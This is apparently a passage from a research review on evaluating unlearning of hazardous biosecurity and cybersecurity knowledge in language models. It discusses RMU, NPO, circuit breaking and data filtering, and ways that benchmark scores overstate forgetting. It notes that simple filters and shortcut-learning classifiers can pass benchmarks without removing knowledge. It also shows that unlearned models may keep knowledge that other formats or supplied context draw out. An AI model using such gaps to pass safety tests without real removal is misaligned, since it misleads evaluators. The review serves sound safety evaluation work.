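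Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method targets. They say SHRED can demote only what appears in the corpus, so it affects only the few questions the corpus covers, while RMU disrupts the model's reasoning about the whole field, including questions on which the corpus has no information. They also argue that the small drop fits their estimate of coverage, but it fits many other estimates too. Zephyr starts 19 points above chance. If it knows the covered questions as well as the rest, falling to chance on 10–15% of the benchmark would lower its score by 1.9 to 2.9 points, and falling to chance on 29% would lower it by 5.5.

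### Low training loss without an effect on the test

A method can also learn the wrong difference between the two corpora. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues describe trouble getting unlearning to work on Gemma-2-2B with WMDP's own corpora and Wikitext, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. They hypothesize that the forget and retain texts differ in many ways unrelated to hazard. A research paper, for instance, has a different style from a Wikipedia article. A model could then satisfy the training objective by behaving badly on anything that looks like a paper. It would still answer a short test question correctly, because the question does not look like a paper.

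To fix this, they had Google's Gemini Flash write question-answer pairs based on passages from each corpus, so that the hazardous and harmless material had the same form. They then used the hazardous pairs as the forget set and an even mix of the harmless pairs and Wikitext as the retain set.

This choice came from trying several combinations of text, and the paper gives no scores for the alternatives, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The remedy also removed incidental differences between the corpora and made the training text look more like the test, so either change could be responsible for any improvement in unlearning. Rewriting only the retain corpus in the style of research papers would help separate their effects.

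Here, unlearning was harder in biology than in cybersecurity, although Hu and colleagues found that the corpus and the questions shared far more words in biology. Shared vocabulary is evidently not enough to make unlearning transfer from the corpus to the questions.

### How little of the corpus is enough

A direct way to test whether the content of the corpus matters is to use less of it. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with two methods on WMDP and MUSE. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that gives about the same result as the whole.

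One of their methods was RMU. The other was negative preference optimization (NPO), which works on the model's predictions and not its activations. For a passage $y$ that follows some text $x$, its forgetting loss is

$$L_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives the passage, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives it, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is high while the passage remains likely. It approaches zero once the passage is much less likely than it was originally, so the pressure to forget fades as training proceeds. A second term, as in RMU, preserves performance on the retain text.

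The study's "full" forget set is the first 600 documents of each WMDP corpus, as in the original RMU experiments. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy after unlearning with all 600 and with random samples of 60 and 30. The accuracies are 100 minus the figures Pal and colleagues report, and the share removed is in brackets. Sample figures are averages over five random draws.

| Forget text | RMU, biology | NPO, biology | RMU, cybersecurity | NPO, cybersecurity |
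|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 64.7% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 600 documents | 30.5% (86%) | 25.9% (98%) | 26.4% (93%) | 31.8% (65%) |
| 60 documents | 27.6% (94%) | 25.5% (99%) | 26.0% (95%) | 31.8% (65%) |
| 30 documents | 28.0% (93%) | 27.5% (94%) | 26.7% (91%) | 32.8% (60%) |

Thirty documents did about as well as 600 in all four columns. The standard deviation of scores between draws was less than two points, except for NPO on cybersecurity, where it was 4.2 points with 30 documents. MMLU scores were also close to those after unlearning with the full set. Three elaborate ways of choosing the documents did not beat random choice by more than this variation would explain.

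Using smaller sets reduced the amount of text needed but not the computation. RMU made one pass through the 600 documents, ten through the 60 and twenty through the 30, so each run processed 600 documents, counting repeats. With six documents, it needed more than 70 passes to get a comparable result.

Thirty documents are about one in 800 of the full biology corpus and can't contain the answers to most of the 1,273 questions, yet accuracy fell almost to chance. The model must therefore have lost the ability to answer questions that the unlearning text didn't cover, as Hu and colleagues propose for RMU. This has an advantage for safety, because nobody can list every dangerous fact, but it also makes RMU's damage to harmless virology unsurprising.

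The NPO results count against another part of the explanation in *SHRED*, that lowering the probability of the forget text itself affects only the questions that the corpus covers. NPO also lowers that probability, but it reduced cybersecurity accuracy by 12.7 points with 600 documents and 11.7 with 30, while MMLU fell by less than two points in both cases. SHRED's small effect may have more to do with how carefully it protects the rest of each passage.

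### Whether the effect also appears on MUSE

The coreset effect is one of the few findings about benchmark artefacts that researchers have tested on two benchmarks, although only WMDP concerns hazards. The effect is clear on the Harry Potter part of MUSE. RMU reduced the model's score for reciting the books from 99.6 to 5.4 with the full forget set, 4.3 with a tenth of it and 4.0 with a twentieth, while NPO reduced it to zero with all three. The smaller sets also did less damage with RMU. The score for knowledge the model should keep fell from 67.0 to 40.3 with the full set, but only to 54.6 with a twentieth.

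The results on news articles are more mixed. NPO with the full set reduced the recitation score from 58.3 to zero, but with a tenth of the set it reduced the score only to 20.5. The score for revealing what the model was trained on, which is ideally zero, was −98.7 before unlearning and −99.6 after NPO with a tenth of the set, so by this measure nothing had improved. With the full set, the score overshot zero and reached 107.4.

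Unequal training could explain some of this. The run with a tenth of the news articles made five passes over them, versus ten over the full set, so it received about a twentieth of the training. On WMDP, the amounts of training were equal. The claim that a small random sample can substantially lower the main scores therefore carries over from WMDP to MUSE. The stronger claim, that using less text loses nothing, does not hold for every measure on news, and even on WMDP it applies only to the test scores. In some of the study's tests, models unlearned with less text regained the knowledge faster during later training on unrelated data.

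### The keyword explanation

Pal and colleagues suggest that a few technical words account for most of the effect of unlearning. They had OpenAI's o1 model mark every word in the biology documents that related to chemistry, biology or disease, deleted the rest, and ran RMU on the marked words. After 300 passes, this produced most of the drop in accuracy seen with the full documents. A random twentieth of the documents contained about 14% of the distinct keywords in the full set, which may help explain why so few documents are enough.

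This fits the way RMU works. The method scrambles the activations only if something marks the text as hazardous, and the name of a pathogen may be enough. But the experiment does not show that the words have to be keywords. Training on an equal number of ordinary words from the same papers would show whether any fragments work. The experiment also covered only biology, so it can't explain the effect on Harry Potter.

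In a follow-up, *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers altered the wording of the forget text while preserving most of its meaning. They masked 30% of the tokens at random in one version and had the model paraphrase each passage in another. Two further versions were paraphrases with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. RMU lowered Zephyr's biology accuracy from 63.9% to 32.3% with the original text, and to between 31.3% and 33.8% with the altered texts. This removed 81% of the model's above-chance accuracy with the original text and 77–84% with the altered texts.

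Masking more than about 30% of the tokens weakened unlearning. A watermark strong enough to turn the paraphrases into broken English also weakened it, leaving accuracy at 37.6%. When the researchers kept only the words that a language model rated most important, RMU worked about as well as with the full text. They also repeated the comparison with NPO on MUSE's Harry Potter books, and every version of the text reduced recitation to almost zero.

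Wang and colleagues also report that models unlearned with altered text shared over 93% of their wrong answers with the model unlearned on the original. They take this to mean that all the models forgot the same knowledge. The overlap is higher than chance would produce, since two unrelated models that each got 68% of the questions wrong would share 68% of their errors. But RMU scrambles a model's activations, which may lead all the models to choose the same answer letter. Their errors would then coincide even if they had lost different knowledge.

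### When the text comes from somewhere else

These variations all started from the official corpus, and replacing it altogether can make a much larger difference. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the WMDP text with three substitutes made with GPT-4o-mini. For the most elaborate, the model divided biosecurity into ten subfields, listed points in each for four levels of reader, and wrote 4,000 short textbook chapters. The team then kept the 20,000 longest sentences. Another was a list of key facts. For the third, the model picked out relevant passages from large public text collections.

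Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, later tested the same kinds of text on one of the same models, Llama 3 8B. The table gives biology accuracy after RMU in both studies, and MMLU accuracy for the later one.

| Forget text | Mistral 7B (Zhu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B (Zhu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B (Xu and colleagues) | MMLU (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
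| None | 67.5% | 71.0% | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| WMDP corpus | 30.9% | 27.8% | 28.4% | 59.1% |
| Textbook sentences | 30.9% | 49.2% | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| Filtered passages | 31.7% | 56.7% | 55.8% | 49.4% |
| List of facts | 45.7% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 62.1% |

On Llama 3, with the same method and questions, the share removed ranged from 94% with the WMDP corpus to nothing with the list of facts. The later study found the same order, and three of its four scores were within about a point of the earlier ones. Its textbook score was much lower, but MMLU also fell by almost 19 points, so the extra forgetting came with a large loss of general performance. On Mistral, the choice of text mattered less, and the textbook sentences did exactly as well as the expert corpus.

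The keyword explanation does not easily account for the list of facts, which presumably contains many biological terms yet had no effect on Llama 3. One possible reason is that RMU used too little of the text. Zhu and colleagues trained for at most 100 steps with four pieces of text in each. A passage from a paper can fill the limit of 512 tokens per piece, while a single fact uses only a small part of it. The keyword experiment on Zephyr, by contrast, made 300 passes over its fragments. Without a comparison that uses equal numbers of tokens, the difference could come from the quantity of text in each step as much as from its content.

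Both studies also tested Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), an unlearning method that trains small adapters, on Llama 3, but they ranked the texts differently. In the first study, the filtered passages worked best, leaving accuracy at 39.6%, and the WMDP corpus worst, at 56.7%. In the second, the WMDP corpus worked best, at 32.2%, and the filtered passages worst, at 68.8%. Five of the six pairwise comparisons between texts reversed, although the base model, method and questions were the same. The training settings probably account for much of this, so a single comparison of forget texts is weak evidence that one is better.

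Simple measures of the text don't predict the results either. Xu and colleagues scored each text for diversity and for relevance, measured by how close the embeddings of its passages are to the embedding of the field's name. The WMDP biology corpus and the list of facts had almost identical relevance scores, and the list was slightly more diverse, but the model's accuracy after RMU differed by 42 points between the two. The text that scored best on both measures, which Llama 3 had written itself, did lower accuracy the most, to 26.5%. In cybersecurity, the model's own text did slightly worse than the official corpus, which the researchers attribute to the model's weaker knowledge of that field.

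The benefit of diversity also differed between fields. Zhu and colleagues removed steps from their textbook procedure to make the sentences more repetitive. This lowered their combined score for forgetting and general ability from 17.8 to between 12.7 and 14.2 in biology, but the score stayed at about 17 in cybersecurity. For Harry Potter, the generated textbook did better than the novels. With RMU on Mistral, both brought accuracy on four-option questions about the books to nearly 25%, but general ability fell by 38% with the novels and by about 1% with the textbook. On Llama 3, the original WMDP biology text had done better than the generated one, so the best kind of forget text in one field may not be best in another.

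Work on unlearning other kinds of knowledge suggests that the choice of text matters even when the amount is fixed. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares two forget sets of 236 examples each, one of which includes facts that support the knowledge to be removed. All five unlearning methods scored 0.033 to 0.167 higher on the study's effectiveness measure with that set, but each also did more harm to nearby knowledge.

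Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model from reciting particular songs and books. They searched a large training corpus for matching text and used what they found as the forget set. Across six models, this reduced the number of passages the models could recite from the chosen works by an average of 21.4% (range 1.0% to 43.1%), but it also reduced the number from works they should have kept by 23.4%. When the researchers instead trained directly on the test passages, so that the training text matched the test exactly, the models almost stopped reciting the chosen works, but they also lost many passages from other works, and some lost general ability.

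## The same questions asked in other forms

Even when the forget corpus matches the questions well, a low score may depend on how the model has to answer. The standard WMDP test only requires a model to choose one of four letters, but a real attacker would need the answer written out. Several teams have therefore put the same questions to unlearned models in other forms. A model that has lost a fact should fail on it in every form, so if its score drops sharply in one form but not in another, at least one of the tests is measuring something besides the knowledge.

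### Scoring each answer on its own

O'Brien and colleagues used the cloze format, in which the model never sees the list of options. The prompt consists of a short instruction, the question and the word "Answer:". The researchers add the first option to the end of the prompt and record how probable the model finds each of its tokens, given everything before it. They do the same for the other three options, so each question takes four runs. With length counted in tokens, an option $a$ made up of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$ gets the score

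$$s(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the prompt. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer, and guessing still earns 25%.

Every token adds a negative number to the sum, so without dividing by $T$, short options would nearly always score highest. For example, if a two-token option has token probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and a six-token option has a probability of 0.25 for each token, the sums of their logarithms are −3.9 and −8.3, so the short option scores higher. The averages are −2.0 and −1.4, so the long option scores higher after dividing.

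OpenAI's o3 model marked 197 of the 1,273 biology questions as answerable only with the options in view, leaving 1,076 that could be asked without them. In some of the 197, one option refers to others, as in "Both A and C". Others ask which of four items is the worst or the best, so the right answer depends on what the other three are. The instructions to o3 also excluded questions that explicitly mention the options, as in "which of the following". Some of those might have been usable with a little rewording.

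In the cloze format, a model can't rule out false options or exploit one that stands out. The format is also harder because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a model that knows the fact may still assign a low probability to the test's wording. Scores are much lower as a result. Without any unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full set, 64.6% on the robust subset and 46.3% in the cloze format.

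Changing the question format also changes the ranking of models without safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested seven such models, and 18 of the 21 pairs keep their order between the robust subset and the cloze questions. In the most striking of the other three, Google's Gemma-3 4B beat the team's own unfiltered model by nine points on multiple choice but fell just behind it on cloze. A reversal between two unlearning methods therefore does not prove that either method hides knowledge from one kind of test.

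### Circuit breaking against data filtering

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking in both formats. They also tested circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training, which trains the safeguard while an adversary perturbs the model's internal activations to elicit the unwanted answers. The accuracies below come from the model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, published by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project. Its multiple-choice figures differ by up to 0.7 points from those in the audit of shortcut questions. A share above 100% means the score fell slightly below chance.

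| Model | Multiple choice (robust subset) | Share removed | Cloze | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | – | 36.34% | – |
| Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 75% | 29.09% | 64% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.42% | 87% | 24.44% | 105% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 42% | 24.44% | 105% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 50% | 26.77% | 84% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.00% | 100% | 26.12% | 90% |
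| Weak filter and circuit breaking | 25.46% | 97% | 26.77% | 84% |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that circuit breaking does slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on cloze. This is right for plain circuit breaking, which beats the strong filter by 5.9 points on multiple choice and loses to it by 4.7 on cloze. Each gap is about two and a half standard errors, and a developer choosing between the two methods would choose differently depending on the test. But circuit breaking with adversarial training ties with the strong filter on cloze, at exactly 24.44%, and is eight points better on multiple choice.

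The two columns also cover different questions. The multiple-choice set leaves out the 405 shortcut questions, while the cloze set leaves out the 197 that need their answer options. The cloze set is 208 questions larger, so it includes at least 208 questions that the audit marked as shortcuts. A cleaner comparison would score the same questions both ways. Because the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance on cloze, each share in the last column has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

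Still, the five models in the model card that had filters of varying strength in both stages of training all lost a larger share of their above-chance accuracy on cloze questions than on multiple choice. With plain circuit breaking, the larger proportional loss was on multiple choice. The five comparisons use the same unfiltered baseline, so they are not independent confirmations.

One possible reason is that circuit breaking damages a skill that helps with multiple-choice questions, while filtering leaves it intact. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a related result. They found that tampering with the filtered models' activations raised scores on multiple choice but not on cloze, and they speculate that the models had learned general heuristics for answering multiple-choice questions.

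The combined models in the table fit this explanation. The strong-filter model was already at chance on cloze, so by that measure it had no hazardous knowledge left. Adding circuit breaking lowered its multiple-choice score by more than ten points. Its cloze score rose by 1.7 points, which is not statistically significant. The multiple-choice drop looks more like lost skill at choosing among biology answers than lost facts. The model's MMLU score also fell, from 43.2% to 39.5%.

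Training had the opposite effect on the unfiltered model. The annealing stage, which included millions of instruction examples and scientific papers, raised the model's multiple-choice accuracy from 38.3% to 43.0% but its cloze accuracy only from 36.1% to 36.3%. One would expect this if annealing mostly taught the model to use the answer options.

The other possibility is that cloze isn't sensitive enough to detect what the filtered models still know. A model with a vague idea of the answer may recognise the right option among four without assigning a high probability to its exact wording. If so, the filters left some knowledge in place, and circuit breaking then removed it. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, but a test on a harmless subject could help. If circuit breaking also lowered multiple-choice scores on ordinary virology but left cloze scores unchanged, the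 models would have lost skill at answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge.

### Written answers

Cloze scoring still has the model judge answers that someone else has written. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, had unlearned models write their own. They applied twelve methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, using biosecurity text to forget and Wikitext to retain, and sorted the methods into three families:

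- Five methods push the model's predictions on hazardous text away from the original model's. They include NPO and a simplified version of it, SimNPO.
- Four disturb internal activations. They are RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, circuit breaking (under the name representation rerouting) and TAR, which adds training against tampering.
- Three train the model to reject questions on the subject: ELM, direct preference optimization (DPO), and a method that combines "I don't know" answers with a term to protect normal ones (IDK+AP).

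The entailment score is the fraction of questions on which the model's written answer implies the correct one, as judged by a small language model trained to tell whether one text implies another. The prompt starts with two worked examples of the expected style, so that a model doesn't lose marks merely for setting out its answer badly. The original model scored 0.70. After unlearning, all the methods in the first family scored between 0.00 and 0.03, and so did TAR. RMU scored 0.16, circuit breaking 0.18 and RMU with adversarial training 0.21. The rejection methods ranged from 0.07 for IDK+AP to 0.38 for ELM. A larger judge and GPT-4o-mini gave somewhat different scores but ranked the methods in almost exactly the same order, so the choice of judge has little effect on the comparison.

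The two kinds of test disagree most clearly about NPO and RMU. Fan and colleagues compared this pair on a second model too, Qwen2.5-14B.

| | NPO, Llama 3 8B | RMU, Llama 3 8B | NPO, Qwen2.5-14B | RMU, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 28% | 27% | 36% | 32% |
| Entailment score | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 46% | 60% | 72% | 76% |

On Llama, RMU and NPO are level on multiple choice, but RMU's written answers contain the correct answer eight times as often as NPO's. On Qwen, RMU is ahead by four points on multiple choice (about two standard errors), while NPO is ahead by six points on written answers (about three standard errors). The same reversal therefore appears on both models, though the multiple-choice evidence for it is weak.

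The example answers that Fan and colleagues print cast doubt on the conclusion that multiple choice makes RMU look better than it is and that NPO removes more knowledge. Asked about a risk of synthesising virus genomes, both unlearned models chose the same wrong letter. When they had to write an answer, NPO's model repeated a meaningless string, and RMU's produced "it is not the way it is added by someone". Both had stopped answering the question, rather than giving a wrong answer in the ordinary sense.

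The models' raw scores for possible next tokens show how multiple choice hides this. NPO pushed the scores for all four letters down to a similar low level, far below those of the nonsense tokens the model would actually have produced. The standard test compares only the four letters, so it records a choice of "D" from a model that would never have written it. After RMU, the overall pattern of scores stayed closer to the original, but the ranking of the four letters changed.

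Multiple-choice tests can misrepresent the general ability a model keeps after unlearning, as well as the knowledge it loses. On Qwen, the NPO model scored only four points below the RMU model on MMLU. But on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where the models had to write out their reasoning, the NPO model solved none and the RMU model solved 90%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, NPO scored 0.14 and RMU 0.45. Fan and colleagues describe the two methods as having similar multiple-choice utility on Llama too, although their MMLU scores there differed by 14 points. DPO showed the opposite pattern, scoring no better than the first family on MMLU but close to the original model on GSM8K and IFEval.

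Estimates of how much RMU removed depend heavily on what one assumes about guessing. Other studies put unmodified Llama 3 8B at about 71% on the multiple-choice biology questions, so a fall to 27% removes 96% of its above-chance accuracy. If guessing earned nothing on written answers, the fall from 0.70 to 0.16 would remove only 77%. But the original model's written answer in the printed example begins with the letter "B", which suggests that the prompt included the options. A model could then guess by copying one of them and would be right about a quarter of the time. A score of 0.16 would be worse than guessing, and scores near zero would reflect an inability to respond more than a lack of knowledge.

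The families are also harder to compare because they were trained differently. The rejection methods used forget text that GPT-4o had rewritten as questions and answers, whereas the other methods used plain text. Some of the variation in written answers may come from how closely each method's training resembled the test.

Fan and colleagues conclude that multiple choice often overstates the success of unlearning. That may be true for RMU on Qwen, where a third of the written answers still contain the correct one. For NPO on Llama, the answers are gone in both tests, but multiple choice overstates how selectively the method removed them. When the team averaged each method's ranks for forgetting and general ability across both formats, RMU had the best balance of the twelve. A low entailment score is a good result only if there is also evidence that the model can still write sensible answers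 about other things.

### Small changes to ordinary questions

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that benchmark results can collapse under benign changes. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used one set of questions to measure forgetting and a separate set to measure what the model retained. TOFU and WMDP alone accounted for 31% of the papers. They objected that a method can do well on such a benchmark by learning to tell the two sets apart, while real questions often involve both kinds of material. To test this, they used only coherent questions on the benchmark's topic and in its language, without optimised prompts or access to the model's parameters.

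Their WMDP experiment altered the harmless MMLU questions and left the hazardous ones unchanged. In each MMLU question, they replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the biology forget corpus. They first dropped 265 questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The questions should have become easier, since the right answer remained and one wrong option was now absurd. For unmodified Zephyr-7B they generally did. For the RMU model, the change lowered accuracy by 28% over the whole of MMLU and by nearly 30% on college biology. These must be percentage points, since the paper describes the resulting scores as close to random and the RMU model scored about 57% on MMLU before the change.

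RMU with latent adversarial training, a newer method intended to be more robust, did even worse. It scored below chance in every category tested.

A single hazardous term among the options seems enough to trigger RMU's scrambling, which supports the idea that its training depends largely on a few technical words. The options of the hazardous questions are full of such terms, so part of RMU's effect on those questions may come from garbled options rather than lost facts. The experiment does not measure how large that part is.

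For TOFU, Thaker and colleagues joined two questions into one prompt, the first about an author the model should have forgotten and the second about one it should remember. A model retrained without the forgotten authors made up an answer to the first question and got the second right, as desired. The team then tested three unlearning methods set to forget 10% of the authors. In their printed example, the model unlearned with a preference-optimization method refused the whole prompt. ECO uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material and corrupts the model's input when it finds one. In this example it left the whole prompt unchanged, and the model named both authors correctly.

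They measured the damage by how much the answer about an author the model was meant to remember overlapped with the correct text. For preference optimization and ECO, the overlap was high when the question was asked alone and much lower when it was paired with a question about an author the model was meant to forget. Gradient ascent, a cruder method that makes the text to be forgotten less likely, scored lower on the question alone but hardly changed when the questions were paired. A method that looked weaker on the standard benchmark was thus the most stable. Because the test covered only three methods and one kind of pairing, it provides a counterexample to the benchmark's ranking but doesn't establish a new one.

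### Methods that fit the form of the test

Thaker and colleagues' second argument is that a fixed format encourages solutions that work only in that format. For TOFU, they wrote a filter that removes no knowledge from the model. It searches the question and the answer for the full name of any author to be forgotten and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. When 1% or 5% of authors were to be forgotten, the filter blocked every question about them. At 10%, it missed one question, which gave only a surname. It never blocked a question about anyone else.

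ECO's good results on WMDP had a similar source. The standard evaluation software introduces each question with a sentence naming its topic. The names of the harmless MMLU topics often included the word "college", while those of the WMDP topics did not, and ECO's classifier had learned to rely on that difference. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the sentence, the classifier sorted only 37% of the questions correctly, which is worse than chance. This criticism applies to the first version of the ECO paper, which was the current one at the time.

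They then trained a simple classifier on the WMDP corpora, but it did no better than chance at recognising hazardous multiple-choice questions, probably because scraped articles look so different from exam questions. When they instead trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and used it as a filter, biology accuracy on the other half fell to 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2%. Cybersecurity accuracy fell only to 39.8%, against 28.2% for RMU. For biology, a filter that leaves all the knowledge in the model can therefore match the best-known unlearning method, provided it has seen questions of the same form.

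The problem also appears outside WMDP and TOFU. Thaker and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained using sentence completions to forget the Harry Potter books could still answer multiple-choice questions about them. They recommend that benchmarks include several formats and keep some hidden until the final evaluation. In 2025, several of the same researchers released BLUR, a benchmark built around the overlap between what a model should forget and what it should retain. Fan and colleagues note that BLUR's robustness tests cover retraining on forgotten material but not ordinary training on unrelated tasks.

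### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A model connected to a search engine can use facts it doesn't remember. O'Brien and colleagues imitated this by asking biology questions with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking still tended to answer wrongly.

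These results agree with the comparison between multiple choice and cloze. Filtering withholds facts but leaves the model able to read about biology, whereas circuit breaking interferes with that ability. Neither is better in every setting. A company that runs its model on its own servers might prefer filtering, because it could give trusted users access to a database of dual-use research and deny it to everyone else. The test did not involve real tool use, since the model did not have to decide what to search for or which document to trust. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the hazardous information, a person could usually find it with the same tool, which limits how much the model contributes.

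All of these experiments use short, self-contained exchanges, and most are in English. Thaker and colleagues deliberately excluded translated questions, and the filtered models work only in English. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation. Longer conversations could change the results for a method like RMU. One hazardous term early on might disrupt everything that follows, or harmless follow-up questions might draw out in pieces what the model fails to state at once.

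Changing the format can show that a result is fragile, but not that it extends to other knowledge. The cloze and entailment scores both come from WMDP's biology questions. If neither those questions nor the forget corpus covers some area of virology, a model could keep its knowledge of that area after unlearning and still score at chance in every format.

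## New questions on the same hazards

Researchers have to ask a model other questions to find out whether it has kept dangerous knowledge that the WMDP questions miss. The most direct test is to take a model that was unlearned with one set of questions in mind and give it a second set about the same hazard. Such tests are rare, and in most of them the second set came from the same writers, papers or pool of questions as the first. Matching results are weaker evidence the more alike the two sets are.

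### The questions the WMDP team withheld

Li and colleagues ran the first such test, on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. They gave these to Zephyr-7B before and after RMU, in the same four-option format as the public questions. Both times, the model did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. The team concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge and that RMU removes some of that knowledge too.

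The first version of their paper reported this check for two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, but it used CUT, RMU's forerunner, which steered activations towards those of a novice. The revised version used RMU but kept only Zephyr, so the evidence on RMU itself comes from a single model.

The paper shows the scores in a chart and does not print them. Suppose the private scores matched the public ones exactly, at 63.7% before RMU and 31.2% after. With 122 questions, a score of 31.2% has a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95% margin of about 8 points either way. On the 1,273 public questions the margin is 2.5 points. The uncertainty grows once the scores go into the share removed. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard errors of the accuracies before and after unlearning, then

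$$\mathrm{SE}(F) \approx \frac{1}{a_0 - c}\sqrt{s_1^2 + (1-F)^2 s_0^2}$$

which here comes to 11 percentage points. The share removed on the private questions could then lie anywhere from about 62% to 100%.

The model's score of 31% is precise enough to rule out a serious failure. If RMU had removed only half of the model's above-chance accuracy on the private questions, the model would have scored about 44%, three standard errors higher. But the sample is too small to distinguish 31% from the score of about 37% expected if RMU had removed 70% of that accuracy.

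The two sets are also very similar, because the same team wrote both from the same threat models and then separated the questions by how sensitive they seemed. If the biology forget corpus includes the papers behind the withheld questions, RMU trained on the source text for both sets.

Li and colleagues describe unlearning on WMDP as correlating with unlearning on the private set. But when one model is measured twice, any two tests on which its score falls will correlate. A method that made Zephyr answer "A" to every question about viruses would have lowered both scores to roughly 25%. Harmless questions written by other people help show how much of the result broad suppression could explain. The table gives the shares removed for all three models that the team unlearned with RMU, calculated from the published accuracies.

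| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU virology | MMLU college biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 84% | 97% | 11% | 83% | 50% |
| Yi-34B | 89% | 108% | 8% | 84% | 64% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82% | 63% | 2% | 79% | 40% |

RMU removed most of the models' measured ability in introductory virology but hardly affected college biology. Its effect evidently extends to anything that resembles virology, dangerous or not. Lower scores on 122 further virology-like questions were therefore to be expected, and they are weak evidence that WMDP measures dangerous knowledge specifically. But if RMU lowers scores on harmless virology questions from an unrelated test, it will probably also lower them on new multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses.

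The case is weaker for cybersecurity. All 122 withheld questions are about biology, and RMU removed a smaller share on MMLU's computer security questions than on WMDP. MMLU has only 100 of these questions, so each share has a standard error of roughly 9 to 14 points, but the share was smaller on MMLU in all three models.

The team could have learned more from the private set by also scoring the three older methods it had tried on Zephyr. Those methods removed between 11% and 51% of above-chance accuracy on the public biology questions. If the private scores had varied in the same way, broad suppression by one method could not have explained the match. Even then, 122 questions would have been too few to distinguish SSD from SCRUB, whose public scores are six points apart. Other researchers can't run this comparison for newer methods because the questions are still private.

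### Questions generated from the forget corpus

Because expert-written questions were scarce, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write them. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology forget corpus and prompted it to write one four-option question about each. They asked for questions about the science of creating biological threats and excluded biodefence. Each question had to make sense without the paper. They also specified the letter of each correct answer in advance so that they could balance the letters.

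They said they wanted questions that experts could answer from memory and that non-experts would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract in front of them. The prompt they printed instead describes a challenging doctoral-level exam that requires deep understanding and solid background knowledge, even with the paper open. It matters which description the finished questions fit better when a model answers without the abstract, because even an unfiltered model may be guessing on very hard questions.

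In the closed-book version of the test, the model sees only the question and its options. O'Brien and colleagues write in a blog post about the study that the filtered model performed at nearly random chance. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error around the chance score of 25% is 2.7 points, so the sample is large enough for a firm result. The filtered models scored roughly 40% on the full set of public WMDP biology questions. The score may be lower on the generated questions because they have fewer giveaways, since the prompt told Claude not to make the correct option the longest. They may also be harder.

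The share of knowledge removed depends on the unfiltered model's score, but the paper gives the closed-book scores only in a chart. When a filtered model scores at chance, filtering has removed everything the test measures if the unfiltered model scored 50%, but almost nothing if it scored 28%. Mistakes in the answer key would also pull both models' scores towards chance and make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

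These questions are new, but they are not independent of the filter. Llama 3.3 70B extracted the filter's 6,178 keywords from 15,231 of the forget-corpus papers, and the questions were generated from abstracts in the same corpus. The filter and the questions therefore share one definition of what counts as hazardous. If the WMDP team collected no papers on a danger, the test would have no questions about it and the filter would have no terms for it. The researchers had set aside 2,444 forget-corpus papers for testing their filters. Drawing the 1,000 abstracts only from those would have made the test somewhat more demanding.

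The filter's breadth may matter more than this overlap. On held-out documents from the WMDP corpora, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. These figures and its overall accuracy of 69% imply that it also flagged about half of the harmless documents. The paper's sample of terms helps explain this, since it includes not only the names of viruses but also "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme found in almost every molecular biology laboratory. A model that has never read a text containing two such terms will do badly on most specialist questions about viruses, whoever writes them. As with RMU, the effect of filtering therefore transfers to nearby questions partly because the method is imprecise.

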